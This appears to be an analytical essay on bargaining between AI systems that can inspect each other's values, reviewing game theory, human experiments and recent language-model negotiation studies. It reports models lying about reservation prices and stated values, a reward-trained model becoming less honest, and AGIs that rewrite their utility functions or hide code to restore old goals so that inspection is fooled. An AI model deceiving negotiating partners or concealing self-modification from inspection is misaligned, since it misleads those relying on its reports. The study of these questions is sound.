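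*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses a broad class of cases in which one party can show evidence but would gain nothing from showing all of it. The payoffs possible in equilibrium are virtually the same as those a designer could achieve by choosing what information to pass on. But some of these equilibria leave the party with the evidence worse off than if it had none to show. None of this protects a party whose records the other side can steal, as in Kokotajlo's story of the French and Russian AGIs.

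### Which failures reading can prevent

Bargaining can fail for reasons unrelated to hidden values. The political scientist James Fearon set out the main ones for war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). In his example, two states are dividing $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. War is then worth $30 to each, so any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31 is better for both. Fearon asks what would stop rational leaders from agreeing on one of these splits.

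One answer is that each state has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. If a state doesn't know how costly war would be for its opponent, it may demand more than the opponent will accept. Powell (2006) describes the choice as a trade-off between risk and return, because a more generous offer makes peace more likely but leaves less for the state that makes it. The seller that has to name a price without knowing b faces the same trade-off. Asking the opponent doesn't help, because it would give whatever answer led to the smallest demand. In July 1914, German leaders received warnings that Russia would fight for Serbia, but they expected Russia to bluff and gave the warnings little weight.

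Reading an opponent's values would show how much it cares about the prize and the costs, which would remove this uncertainty about its willingness to fight. But states can also hide their military strength. If each state in Fearon's example were certain of winning, each would value war at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy both. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan could hardly correct the Russians by explaining how it planned to win, since that would have made winning harder. Russia could have learned what Japan wanted by reading its utility function, but it would have had to read Japan's beliefs and plans too to learn how well its army could fight.

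*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same model to conflict between people and AI systems with broadly human abilities. It expects both kinds of information to be hard to get, because what such systems can do is hard to measure and the systems are hard to interpret.

Fearon's other main answer is that states may be unable to commit to a deal. He assumes here that each side understands the other's motives perfectly. Suppose that a declining state has an 80% chance of winning a war this year but only a 20% chance from next year on. Control of all the disputed territory is worth 1 a year, and each year counts for 10% less than the one before, so permanent control is worth 10. Each side loses 1 if they fight. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. If it waits, its rival will leave it only a tenth of the territory from next year on, which is just enough to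 make fighting pointless. Waiting is therefore worth only 1.9, even if the rival gives up everything this year. A permanent split that gave the declining state three quarters of the territory would be worth 7.5 to it and 2.5 to the rival, whose own expected value from war is 1. Both would prefer that split to war, but both know that the rival would break the agreement next year.

Reading each other's values perfectly would not prevent this war, and could even remove any doubt that the rival will break the agreement. A large advantage from striking first can cause the same problem, because each side may be unable to trust the other not to attack, no matter how they divide the prize.

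Fearon also considers prizes that cannot be divided, such as a throne, but finds them a less convincing cause of war because states can usually add money, trade concessions on other issues or draw lots. Computing power is easy to divide. For AI systems, the commitment problem looks like a more serious limit on what they can gain by reading each other's utility functions.

### Disclosure with conditions attached

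DiGiovanni and Clifton study agents that can both prove their private information and make binding promises. These agents disclose information only to a partner whose program commits it to using the information in an agreed way. In the paper's example, a country has either a strong or a weak army, and a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors who assess the army would also find the weak point, and their government could then launch a sneak attack there.

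In an example that fits their model, a strong army wins a war with probability 0.6 and a weak one with probability 0.3. The territory is worth 1, and war costs each side 0.1. If the other government thinks the army is probably weak, it offers 0.2 of the territory, the least that a weak country would accept. A strong country rejects this and fights, since it expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war. The other government expects 0.3 from war, and the remaining 0.2 is wasted. Letting in the inspectors would raise the offer to 0.5, which is no better than fighting, and would expose the weak point, so a strong country keeps them out and fights.

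The strong country can solve this problem by admitting the inspectors only if the other government has bound itself to offer 0.6 and not to attack the weak point. The strong country then gets 0.6 instead of 0.5, and the other gets 0.4 instead of 0.3. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), the workshop version of the work, explains that the country wouldn't need these conditions if the inspectors could verify the army's strength without finding the weak point. A strong country would then gladly show its strength, and a refusal would reveal weakness.

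In the general model, each agent chooses a program that fixes what it will do and which agents it will disclose its information to, depending on the other agents' programs. If the others have chosen the expected programs, the agent discloses its information and carries out the agreed deal. Otherwise it withholds the information and punishes whoever deviated. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents can reach any feasible outcome in equilibrium, including any efficient one, if each agent gets at least as much as it could expect when the others punish it.

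The buyer and the seller could therefore agree to show each other their values, trade whenever b is greater than s, and split the gain evenly. Together they would get the full 1/6. This doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, because their procedure has to give traders who can only make claims about their values a reason to be honest, while the traders here prove their values.

Conditional disclosure can save a deal that would otherwise fail, but it doesn't determine how the gains are divided. A and B can each leave the other with zero by refusing to deal. Every split of the 100 units gives both at least that much, so under this result any split could be an equilibrium. A could offer to reveal the curvature of its utility function on condition that B still accepts an even split, but B would then have no use for what it learned.

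It also assumes that agents can prove their information but cannot forge it, that each knows the program it has inspected is the one the other will run, and that both trust a shared source of random numbers. Each program's decision also depends on the other's, which makes the reasoning circular. DiGiovanni and Clifton's practical version lets each program simulate the other, with a small chance at each step of disclosing and cooperating unconditionally so that the simulation eventually ends. A cheat can exploit this, but if the chance is 1%, it can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

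A harder problem is that an agent's code may contain its private information, so the other side could learn everything while checking whether the conditions hold. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for strategy separate from the code for private information. Alternatively, copies of both agents could inspect each other inside a secure box that reports only what their programs agree to disclose and deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out more. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* also suggests inspecting copies, but warns that AGIs might still fight, partly because of strategic pressures early in their development. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical and that different agents' commitments may be incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton had already acknowledged in 2023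 that no human institution or AI system yet had the transparency and commitment their result requires, and that agents from different developers might not understand each other's commitments unless the developers had coordinated in advance.

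## Experiments that vary what bargainers know

The results in the last section concern ideal bargainers, who never miscalculate and care only about their utility functions. Experimenters have also tested real bargainers, first people and more recently language models (AI systems that produce text). In all the experiments below, the experimenter assigned each side its values and decided who else would learn them. The experiments therefore test what bargainers do once they know each other's values, but not whether one AI system could learn those values from another's code or records.

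### Dividing lottery tickets

To test the Nash solution, an experimenter has to know the players' utility functions, including their attitudes to risk, but an early study by Nydegger and Owen treated money as utility. In that study, which Roth and Malouf (1982) describe in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, 30 pairs of students bargained face to face, each pair once. Ten pairs divided a dollar, and all of them chose 50 cents each. Ten more pairs also split a dollar equally, even though one player could take no more than 60 cents, which fits contraction independence. The last ten divided 60 poker chips, worth 1 cent each to one player and 2 cents each to the other. The Nash solution gives each player 30 chips, because doubling the value of one player's chips only changes the unit of that player's utility. Instead, all ten pairs gave the first player 40 chips and the second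 20, so that each earned 40 cents.

This counts against Nash's theory only if money was a good measure of the students' utility. Roth and Malouf (1979) avoided that assumption in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining* by having players divide lottery tickets. Each player had their own prize, and a player with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning it. If they failed to agree, neither won anything. Since a player could only win the prize or get nothing, attitudes to risk had no effect. If we set the utility of winning at 1 and of losing at 0, 40% of the tickets has a utility of 0.4. Under these rules, even A and B would have the same utility function, and the Nash solution would give each of them half the tickets.

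Each player therefore knew the other's utility for every possible deal, even without knowing the other's prize. Any rule that depends only on utilities and treats both sides alike predicts an even split of the tickets, whether or not the players know each other's prizes.

Roth and Malouf told the players in 11 pairs about both prizes and each player in 8 pairs only about their own. The players sat at separate terminals, exchanged typed messages, and played four games against different anonymous opponents. The table shows the first player's average share of the tickets minus the second player's, in percentage points.

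| Prizes (first player, second player) | Both prizes known | Only own prize known |
|---|---|---|
| $1, $1 | 0 | 0 |
| $1, $1, second player limited to 60% of tickets | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25, $3.75 | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25, $3.75, second player limited to 60% of tickets | 21.6 | 2.5 |

Players split the tickets almost evenly when they knew only their own prizes, but the player with the smaller prize got more tickets when they knew that the prizes were unequal. A lead of 50 points would have equalized their expected winnings, since 75% of $1.25 equals 25% of $3.75. The average lead of 34.6 points is a little misleading, because few pairs settled near it. Roth (1986) explains in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* that agreements in such games tended to cluster around two points, equal chances and equal expected winnings.

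Knowing the prizes let the players compare their gains in dollars, which they couldn't do from utility functions alone because the units of those functions are arbitrary. The players learned nothing new about each other's utility functions from the prizes. They already knew everything that Nash's theory requires, and they still used other information to decide what was fair.

The even splits among the players who knew only their own prizes don't show that Nash's theory is right either. Players may simply divide whatever they are bargaining over equally. Roth and Malouf (1982) also report an experiment in which players who didn't know each other's payoffs systematically violated scale invariance.

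Roth first thought that knowing the prizes mattered because it gave players more arguments to use. He, Malouf and Murnighan tested this in 1981 by stating the prizes in chips, a design described in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982). Some players knew how many chips the other's prize contained but not what those chips were worth in money. They could make the same arguments about chips that earlier players had made about dollars, such as that the player with the smaller prize should get more tickets. But they divided the tickets about evenly, much like players who knew nothing about the other's prize. Players apparently accepted an inequality in dollars, but not in chips, as a reason for a larger share. Roth concluded that the effect of knowing the prizes was partly social and depended on a shared sense of which demands were credible.

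### Knowing what the other side knows

In the 1979 experiment, either both players knew both prizes or neither did. Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, also tested cases where only one player knew both. One player had a $20 prize and the other a $5 prize. Either both players knew both prizes, only the $20 player did, only the $5 player did, or each player knew only their own.

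Roth and Murnighan also varied whether this arrangement was *common knowledge*, meaning that both players knew it, both knew that both knew it, and so on. In half the pairs, both players read the same instructions, which stated who would learn what. Players in the other pairs learned only that their opponent might or might not know their prize. The four arrangements and two sets of instructions gave eight versions of the game.

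The agreements depended mainly on what the $5 player knew. In the four versions where that player knew only their own prize, agreements clustered around an even split of the tickets. In the four where that player knew both prizes, a second cluster appeared at 80% for the $5 player and 20% for the $20 player, which gives each an expected $4. Telling only the $20 player about both prizes did not create this second cluster, perhaps because a player with the larger prize has little reason to mention the difference.

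Players failed to agree significantly more often in two of the eight versions. In both, the $5 player knew both prizes, but it was not common knowledge which prizes each player knew. The failure rate was highest, at 33%, when the $20 player did not know the other's prize and the $5 player was unaware of this. Roth explains that when a $5 player revealed their prize, the $20 player might honestly doubt it, and the $5 player couldn't tell whether the doubt was sincere or a ploy.

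In the other version with frequent failures, both players knew both prizes, but neither could be sure that the other did. Pairs failed less often when it was common knowledge that both knew the prizes, although their agreements still fell into two clusters.

In the versions without common knowledge, the $5 players gained nothing on average from knowing both prizes. They got more tickets when they reached a deal, but they also failed to reach one more often, which cancelled out the gain. The $20 players did no better when they knew both prizes than when they knew only their own. They did worse when the $5 player knew both, because they then made fewer deals and got fewer tickets from each. Roth points out that neither type of player could have gained by behaving as players of the same type did in another of these versions. They were bargaining sensibly given what they knew, even though holding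 out for better terms made some negotiations fail.

If AI systems behave like the people in Roth and Murnighan's experiment, how they learn each other's values will matter. In Kokotajlo's story of the French and Russian AGIs, each learns about the other through espionage. Spies usually hide what they have stolen, so each side might know the other's values without knowing how much the other knew. People in the experiment most often failed to agree under this kind of uncertainty. A mutual inspection that both sides could see would be closer to the versions of the experiment with common knowledge.

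Roth and Schoumaker proposed that information about prizes affects bargaining by changing what each player expects the other to accept. They imagine someone who has bargained many times and always received 80% of the money, unaware that every opponent was working for the experimenter. If the next opponent knows this history and both must write down a final demand, it is very risky for that opponent to ask for more than 20%. In their experiment, they gave players different expectations and found that these could sustain themselves, leading to different payoffs from the same game. Knowing each other's utility functions doesn't determine which expectations two bargainers will share.

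### Misstating values when honesty pays

People also misstate their values when they would do better to be honest. The last section described a program, funded by an outside subsidy, in which each side trades at the value the other reports, so honesty is the best strategy. Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, tested this program with 40 students.

Half the students were buyers and half were sellers. They played 50 rounds, each with a randomly chosen partner. The item was worth between 0 and 100 to the seller and between 0 and 200 to the buyer, and each knew only their own value. Each made one offer, and they traded if the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's.

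Suppose the item is worth 30 to the seller and 80 to the buyer, who offers 80. The buyer pays what the seller asks, and the seller receives what the buyer offers, so the seller earns 50 (80 minus 30) whether it asks for 30 or 60. Asking for 60 can't raise the seller's earnings, and it would lose the sale to any buyer who offered between 30 and 60. The buyer would also pay 30 more than if the seller had asked for 30.

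Parco and Rapoport ran the same game in 2004, along with a version without the subsidy, in which players could earn more by exaggerating. They described the subsidy as a separate bonus, so their students may not have noticed that it removed any gain from exaggerating. Parco and Murphy told players directly that their own offer affected only whether there was a deal, not how much they earned from it. The table compares the three versions.

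| | No subsidy | Subsidy described as a bonus | Subsidy with plainer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds that ended in a deal | 54.4% | 60.4% | 67.7% |
| Buyers' offers that were exactly truthful | 9.7% | – | 30.9% |
| Sellers' offers that were exactly truthful | 2.5% | – | 22.2% |
| Buyers' offers more than 5 below their value | 67.9% | – | 44.9% |
| Sellers' offers more than 5 above their value | 81.2% | – | 40.5% |

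The subsidy and the clearer instructions both helped, but pairs still missed about 11% of the worthwhile trades, and they would have made all of them by being honest. The students improved with practice. An honest seller would raise the asking price by 1 for each extra unit the item was worth to them. Sellers raised it by 0.72 on average in the first 25 rounds and by 0.85 in the last 25.

Some of the dishonest offers made strategic sense. A buyer who valued the item at 150 could offer only 100 and still be sure of a deal with any honest seller. Several buyers did so, which reduced the sellers' earnings. Three sellers often asked for less than the item was worth to them, apparently inviting buyers to join them in collecting more of the subsidy. But a seller who asked for more than the item was worth to them gained nothing and risked losing a sale. Parco and Murphy suggest that people may have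 a persistent bias towards misstating their values, a habit that serves them well in ordinary haggling.

Armstrong and others looked for rules under which nobody gains by lying. These students' behaviour suggests that people may still misstate their values under such a rule, even after being told how it works. If A and B could read each other's values, the result would not depend on either of them recognising that honesty was best.

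### Language models that know each other's limits

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, ran a similar comparison with language models. A buyer and a seller haggled over one of ten cheap goods, such as a kilogram of rice or a can of tuna. Each had a *reservation price*, the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would accept. In each of up to six rounds, they sent each other a message and an offer at the same time, and they traded under the rules of the double auction.

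The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B, with the same model playing both sides. Each model played 80 games in each of four conditions: both sides knew both reservation prices, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each knew only its own. A side that didn't know the other's reservation price knew the range that price came from. The table shows the buyer's average share of the possible gain, and the seller got nearly all the rest.

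| Model | Both know | Only seller knows both | Only buyer knows both | Each knows only its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 32% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 35% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 37% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 33% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 35% | 40% |

When both sides knew both prices, they came fairly close to an even split, which is the Nash solution here. When only one side knew both prices, that side got the smaller share. In the last section's example, by contrast, a seller that could read the buyer's value took almost the whole gain. In all five models, the side that knew both prices did worse when its partner didn't know them. As the seller, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 29% of the gain when only it knew both prices and 48% when both sides did.

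Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed side opened with an ambitious offer and the informed side made concessions towards it. The experiment did not test this explanation separately. The rules also differed from those in the last section, where the seller could name a final price that the buyer had to accept or reject. Here both sides made offers at the same time, so neither could name a final price, and knowing the other's limit was less of an advantage.

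The study provides little evidence about whether knowledge prevents failed deals, because at least 97.5% of the games in every condition ended in a deal. The researchers chose the prices so that trade was always worthwhile. For rice, a price of $2.10 was certain to suit both sides, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't apply.

The informed side also misled its partner. GPT-5.2 rated each conversation for honesty on a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 meant an outright lie about the reservation price, 1 meant misleading claims that were not technically lies, and 2 meant keeping quiet without misleading. When only one side knew both prices, the informed side's average scores ranged from 1.01 to 1.26. In one game where each side knew only its own price, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller that would have accepted $1.32 for a loaf of bread claimed it couldn't go below $2.30. The buyer would have paid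 up to $2.64 and settled at $2.30, so the seller got about three quarters of the gain. The researchers did not rate games where both sides knew both prices, so the study can't show whether that knowledge made the models more honest.

They then further trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it for the share of the gain it won. They trained it first as a buyer that knew both prices, facing an untrained seller that knew only its own. Compared with an untrained buyer, the trained buyer lowered the average price by about 45% of the possible gain, and its honesty rating fell by about 0.35, although the reward did not include honesty.

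The trained models also did better when both sides knew both reservation prices. A trained buyer then lowered the price by about 30% of the possible gain, and a trained seller raised it by 37% or 48%, depending on the training method. So knowing the opponent's reservation price did not get the untrained side an even split. This may be due more to the limits of small models than to how bargaining works in general. Qwen3-8B ran without the step-by-step reasoning that stronger models use, and when one trained seller faced untrained buyers that didn't know its reservation price, the average price was slightly above the most the buyers should have been willing to pay.

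Training one model to play both roles against itself also led to uneven splits, which favoured the seller, and to fewer deals. When only the buyer knew both prices, one version achieved 83% of the possible gains, compared with 90% before training.

### Fines for misstatement

The bargaining task in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) resembles A and B's problem more closely. Two copies of a language model divide 100 tokens. Each privately learns how much a token is worth to it, and after three rounds of discussion each states a value. They then receive tokens in proportion to the stated values, so if one states 20 and the other 80, they get 20 and 80 tokens.

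This rule strongly rewards exaggeration, since stating a higher number always brings more tokens. The experiment never let one side see the other's true value. Instead, it varied the fine for misstatement, which was 0, 80 or 250 units of utility. Zaman and colleagues chose 80 so that a lie would roughly break even when the two values were furthest apart, and 250 so that it would not be worthwhile. They also varied the gap between the two values and the instructions, which ranged from requiring honesty to calling misrepresentation a legitimate tactic. They ran 5,400 games with six models: Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. (The technical names they list for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are those of GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, so the versions they tested are uncertain.)

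The fine affected lying about twice as much as the instructions did, and the gap between the values had little effect. At the highest fine, lying fell almost to zero in the five models that reason step by step before they answer, but it barely changed in Llama, the only model that does not. Zaman and colleagues think that Llama was not weighing the fine against the gain. Llama still lied less overall than Claude, at 9.5% compared with 11.9%.

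The size of the lies varied more sharply between models. The true values ran from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a statement as a lie if it was more than 10% too high. Only 6% of Claude's lies and 1% of Llama's exceeded the true value by more than 200, compared with between 76% and 100% for each of the other four models. Among those four, some stated values were as high as a trillion.

Some of these lies deceived nobody. In one game with no fine, a token was worth 1 to one copy of Claude and 80 to the other. If both had been honest, the first would have received about one token. The first copy admitted that its value was modest and proposed that they state the same number. The second replied that it would state its true value of 80 and invited the first to match it. The first did so, and they split the tokens evenly. The researchers counted this as a lie by the first copy, although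 its partner had suggested it. The two were really disagreeing about whether an even or a proportional split was fairer, much as Roth's players disagreed about whether to equalise chances or winnings.

Zaman and colleagues could fine every false statement because they had assigned the true values themselves. B could threaten A with a similar fine only if B could check A's statement. If B could check only A's current utility function, A could avoid the fine by changing that function before making its statement.

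## Changing one's values before they are read

If B can check what A currently wants, A cannot pretend to be indifferent to risk, but it can change its values so that it is. Suppose A knows that B will read its utility function tomorrow, and tonight it replaces √x with x in its own code. B then correctly reads that A values every unit equally, and A gets 50 units, as it would have with a successful lie. Those units are worth 7.07 by A's original function, compared with 5.77 if it had not changed its values, and B gets 16.7 fewer units.

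The inspection even helps A. Without it, B could refuse to believe A's claim to be indifferent to risk. Once A has rewritten itself, B can confirm the claim by inspecting A. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) lists three conditions that are likely to hold in most cases where an AGI wants to change its utility function: it expects to do better by the standard of its old function, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe the function. The third condition is met when agents can read each other's current values.

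### Strategic moves and delegates

The idea is much older than the debate about AI. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described strategic moves, in which a player gains by making some of its own options worse. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, and an enemy that sees this may decide not to attack. Changing one's values can have the same effect by removing the wish to retreat.

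Someone who can't change their own values can send an agent with different ones. Vickers (1985) and Fershtman and Judd (1987) studied this in models of competing firms, where each owner hires a manager and openly chooses what to reward. An owner who wants only profit may still earn the most by rewarding the manager partly for sales.

For example, suppose two firms sell similar products, and each firm's profit is its output multiplied by (10 − its own output − half its rival's output). If both managers maximise profit, each firm produces 4 and earns 16. Now suppose the first owner pays its manager a small bonus for each unit sold, and the manager raises output to 4.1. The second manager knows about the bonus, expects the first firm to produce more, and cuts output to 3.975. The first firm's profit rises to about 16.04. The owner can offset the bonus by lowering the manager's fixed salary,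 so the owner earns more with a manager who isn't trying to maximise the firm's profit.

### Why a small distortion almost always pays

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, prove that such distortions pay in almost every game of a broad class. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Two players, i and j, each act to maximise their true payoffs and are in equilibrium. Then i acquires a utility function that differs slightly from its true payoff. Call the size of the difference t.
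2. This affects i's true payoff directly, because i acts differently, and indirectly, because j sees the difference and also acts differently.
3. In equilibrium, i had already chosen its best action. Its payoff is flat at that point, like the ground at the top of a hill, so a small step away costs almost nothing.
4. Nothing makes i's payoff flat with respect to j's action, because j was choosing what was best for j. When j responds, i's payoff therefore usually changes in proportion to t.
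5. So a small distortion in one direction makes i better off. A small distortion in the other direction makes it worse off.

In symbols, let π be i's true payoff and let x and y be the actions of i and j. As t moves away from zero, i's payoff changes at the rate

(∂π/∂x)(dx/dt) + (∂π/∂y)(dy/dt).

The first term is zero because ∂π/∂x is zero in equilibrium. Most of the proof shows that the second term is zero only in exceptional games.

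In the example of the two firms, the first firm loses much less from a small increase in output than it gains from the rival's reaction. If the first manager raises output by d, the firm loses d² before the rival reacts and gains 0.5d + 0.125d² from the reaction. When d is 0.1, it loses 0.01 and gains about 0.051. When d is 0.01, it loses 0.0001 and gains about 0.005. The best increase is about 0.29, because beyond that the loss grows faster than the gain.

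Both firms can do this. Heifetz and colleagues use the same game as an example, with overconfidence in place of a sales bonus, and report that a population of such players ends up with a particular degree of overconfidence. With the numbers above, each firm would then produce about 4.2 and earn 15.5, which is less than if neither could distort its aims. If each firm's output instead raised the other's profit, for example because the products were used together, the same process would increase each firm's profit from 44.4 to 46.3. A and B cannot both gain this way, because every unit that A gains comes from B.

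The theorem requires actions that can vary smoothly and an equilibrium that isn't at the edge of what is possible. Otherwise, a small distortion may leave everyone's behaviour unchanged. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to A and B, because a bargaining rule sets their split. But the same reasoning explains why A will nearly always want to change its values at least a little.

If A raises its exponent from 0.5 to 0.51, the Nash solution gives it 33.8 units instead of 33.3, which is worth about 0.7% more by its original function. The drawback is that A must later act on its altered values. Suppose A is then offered a project that will either double its units or lose them all. The original A would accept if the chance of success were at least 70.7%, and the altered A would accept at 70.2%. Their choices differ only between those two figures, where the original A would see little difference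 between accepting and refusing. If the chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, the expected loss from the altered values is about 0.002% of A's utility, hundreds of times smaller than the gain.

Changing the exponent to 1 is riskier. An A that values units linearly would accept any project with a better than even chance of doubling its stake. If it stakes its 50 units on a 51% chance of doubling them, the gamble is worth only 5.1 by the original function, less than the 5.77 A could have had without changing its values. A would have to weigh what it gains in the negotiation against the effects of every decision it makes afterwards with its new values. Sending a delegate avoids this problem, as long as the delegate hands over the units after the talks, because A keeps its original values, including its caution.

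Distorted values can also spread without anyone planning it. Heifetz and colleagues model evolution in a population where players with different distortions meet at random. Types that earn more become more common, either because they have more descendants or because others imitate them. The population almost never settles on players that simply maximise their true payoff, contrary to the common argument that competition weeds out everyone else. A companion paper, *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007), gives conditions under which the population settles on a single type of distortion. Something similar could happen to AI systems if companies kept copying whichever version of a bargaining program got the best deals.

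### When others can see values only some of the time

A distortion that nobody can see affects only its owner's actions, and makes them worse. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) let players evolve any preferences and varied the chance that a player could see its opponent's, from never to always. If preferences are always visible, only efficient outcomes can be stable. If they are never visible, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium for players who care only about their true payoffs.

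These results mostly still hold when preferences are almost always or almost never visible. The exception is that some inefficient equilibria that are stable when preferences are completely hidden can become unstable if there is even a tiny chance of seeing those preferences.

For example, suppose everyone follows a convention that earns each player 1, although a better one would earn each of them 2. Players who fail to match get nothing. A few newcomers care only about matching. They follow the old convention with everyone else, so they lose nothing. But if newcomers recognise each other in one meeting out of a hundred, they can switch to the better convention in that meeting and earn 2 each. This gives them a slight advantage, so they spread.

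According to *A note on evolution of preferences*, the breakdown occurs when the signal is rare but reveals the opponent's preferences completely. If the signal is almost uninformative, every equilibrium in which each player would lose by deviating remains stable, however often the signal arrives. An inspection that rarely succeeds can therefore have more influence than one that always yields a little information.

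Heifetz and colleagues also tested their result with imperfect observation. In the two-firm game, they let each player see the other's distortion plus a random error of limited size. Players without distortion still didn't take over. Heifetz and colleagues could show this only for an example, because games with hidden information usually have many equilibria and the answer can depend on which one the players reach.

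Making inspections less reliable therefore probably wouldn't solve the problem for A and B. Suppose B's inspections succeed only one time in ten, and B assumes A's utility function is √x whenever an inspection fails. If A rewrote itself to value units linearly, it would still gain 16.7 units one time in ten. A would gain nothing only if B never saw the change, but then B would again have to rely on what A says.

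### The agent that cannot accept less than 80 percent

So far A has only made its utility function straighter. Miller and colleagues consider a more drastic change. In their example, two agents have to split $100 and get nothing if they fail to agree, and one has given itself a utility function under which any share below, say, 80% is extremely bad. The other will probably let it have $80, since $20 is better than nothing. For A, 80 units of computing power would be worth 8.94 by its original function, compared with 7.07 for an even split.

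If both agents have changed themselves in this way, they get nothing. A and B also got nothing earlier when each falsely claimed to need 99 units, but either could have saved the deal by dropping its claim. An agent that has really changed has no false claim to drop. Its current utility function ranks accepting 20 units below having no deal, so it rationally refuses.

The two can avoid this only at an earlier stage, when each decides whether to change. Suppose they decide at the same time, and an agent that changes cares only about getting 80 units. These are the results:

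| | B stays as it is | B needs 80 units |
|---|---|---|
| A stays as it is | A 33.3, B 66.7 | A 20, B 80 |
| A needs 80 units | A 80, B 20 | Both get nothing |

Each agent wants to change if the other stays as it is, and to stay as it is if the other changes. In one equilibrium only A changes, and in another only B does. If neither can predict the other's choice, there is a third, in which A changes 40% of the time and B about 41%. Both then change, and lose the whole stock, about one time in six. Judged by their original functions, both do worse on average than if neither could change. A's expected utility falls from 5.8 to 5.2, and B's from 66.7 to 48. An agent that could change first and prove it would get the 80 units, so both have a reason to hurry.

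An experiment with people gives some support to the idea that delegates make bargaining less efficient. Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000) noted in *Bargaining Through Agents* that face-to-face bargaining is extremely efficient in the laboratory, yet real negotiations often break down. They thought this was because real negotiations usually take place between agents rather than the people they represent. They found substantially more inefficiency when people bargained through agents. Two tough delegates facing each other would produce that result, but human agents can also fail for other reasons, such as misjudging what their side would accept.

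Miller and colleagues offer the 80% agent as a simple illustration and don't predict that AGIs will choose this particular change. They say we should be very uncertain about how an AGI would alter itself for negotiations, because negotiations vary so much. Their broader argument is about the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. AI theorists usually expect an AI to protect its goal. A system that wants paperclips will normally refuse to switch to wanting thumbtacks, because it judges the switch by how many paperclips would result. But if other agents can see its goal, changing that goal can lead to more paperclips. A more intelligent system is more likely to notice this, so its goals would depend partly on its intelligence.

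Some of these changes help both sides. In one example, an AGI promises to reward a person named Alice if she treats it well. Alice knows that the AGI will have no reason to keep its promise once she has treated it well, so she treats it badly. If the AGI visibly changes its utility function so that breaking the promise would be very bad by its own standards, Alice can rely on the promise and both are better off. A rule against all self-modification would also prevent helpful changes like this one.

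An AGI would do better still if its change only appeared permanent. Miller and colleagues imagine one that hides a program near its own code to restore its old utility function later. A could then get 50 units in the talks and regain its caution before anyone offered it a gamble. B could read A's current utility function correctly and still miss the program, because the program isn't part of that function. But the possibility of this trick also makes self-modification less attractive. The changed A would not want to be changed back, so it might spend resources searching for such a program, and other agents would trust the change less.

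Repeated changes can also turn out badly for the agent that started them. Suppose an AGI that wants paperclips forms an alliance with one that wants thumbtacks, and each agrees to value both equally. They then meet a powerful third AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. Giving in is worthwhile by their shared function because the three of them can make so many extra thumbtacks. The first AGI ends up hating what it originally wanted, although it agreed to each step. Miller and colleagues suggest that it could have protected itself by making its first change so that it would later refuse any change that was bad by its original standard. But an agent that still protected its old goals might be a less convincing ally.

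They expect the pressure to be greatest where many AGIs with the same technology compete for scarce resources, even a slight disadvantage is fatal, and the AGIs don't coordinate to limit the competition. Each would then give up more and more of its original goal to influence the others, until almost none of it was left. These are strong assumptions, and the authors note that AGIs might agree to limit how far they change.

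### Letting the rule make the changes

Perhaps a bargaining rule could remove the need for self-modification by making the useful changes itself. This idea came up in a LessWrong discussion about how AIs that know each other's source code should share the gains from cooperation. One participant objected to a proposed rule because an AI could get a better deal by changing its utility function beforehand. The author of the proposal agreed, but thought that most bargaining was open to such tricks and that a rule without the problem was a long way off. The objector replied that it was easy to construct one:

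1. Work out how each player would want to modify its utility function under the old rule.
2. Apply the old rule to the modified functions.
3. Make the result the outcome under the new rule.

Suppose A and B apply this to the Nash solution and allow only utility functions that always rise and never get steeper. A straight line is then the best choice for each side, as it was when they could lie, so the new rule gives each of them 50 units. A gains nothing by rewriting itself, because the rule already treats its utility function as a straight line. A also keeps its real utility function, so it won't later stake its 50 units on a 51% chance of doubling them. This is better than letting A rewrite itself, and it wastes no computing power.

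In exchange, the rule no longer responds to risk aversion, which accounted for the whole difference between the Nash solution and an even split. B gets 50 units instead of 66.7, just as it would if A had lied. The objector accepted that the new rule might lose some of the old rule's attractive properties, but replied that the old rule never really had them if the players could modify themselves. This is a fair answer as long as B can see only A's current utility function, but it would not hold if B could find out that A started with √x.

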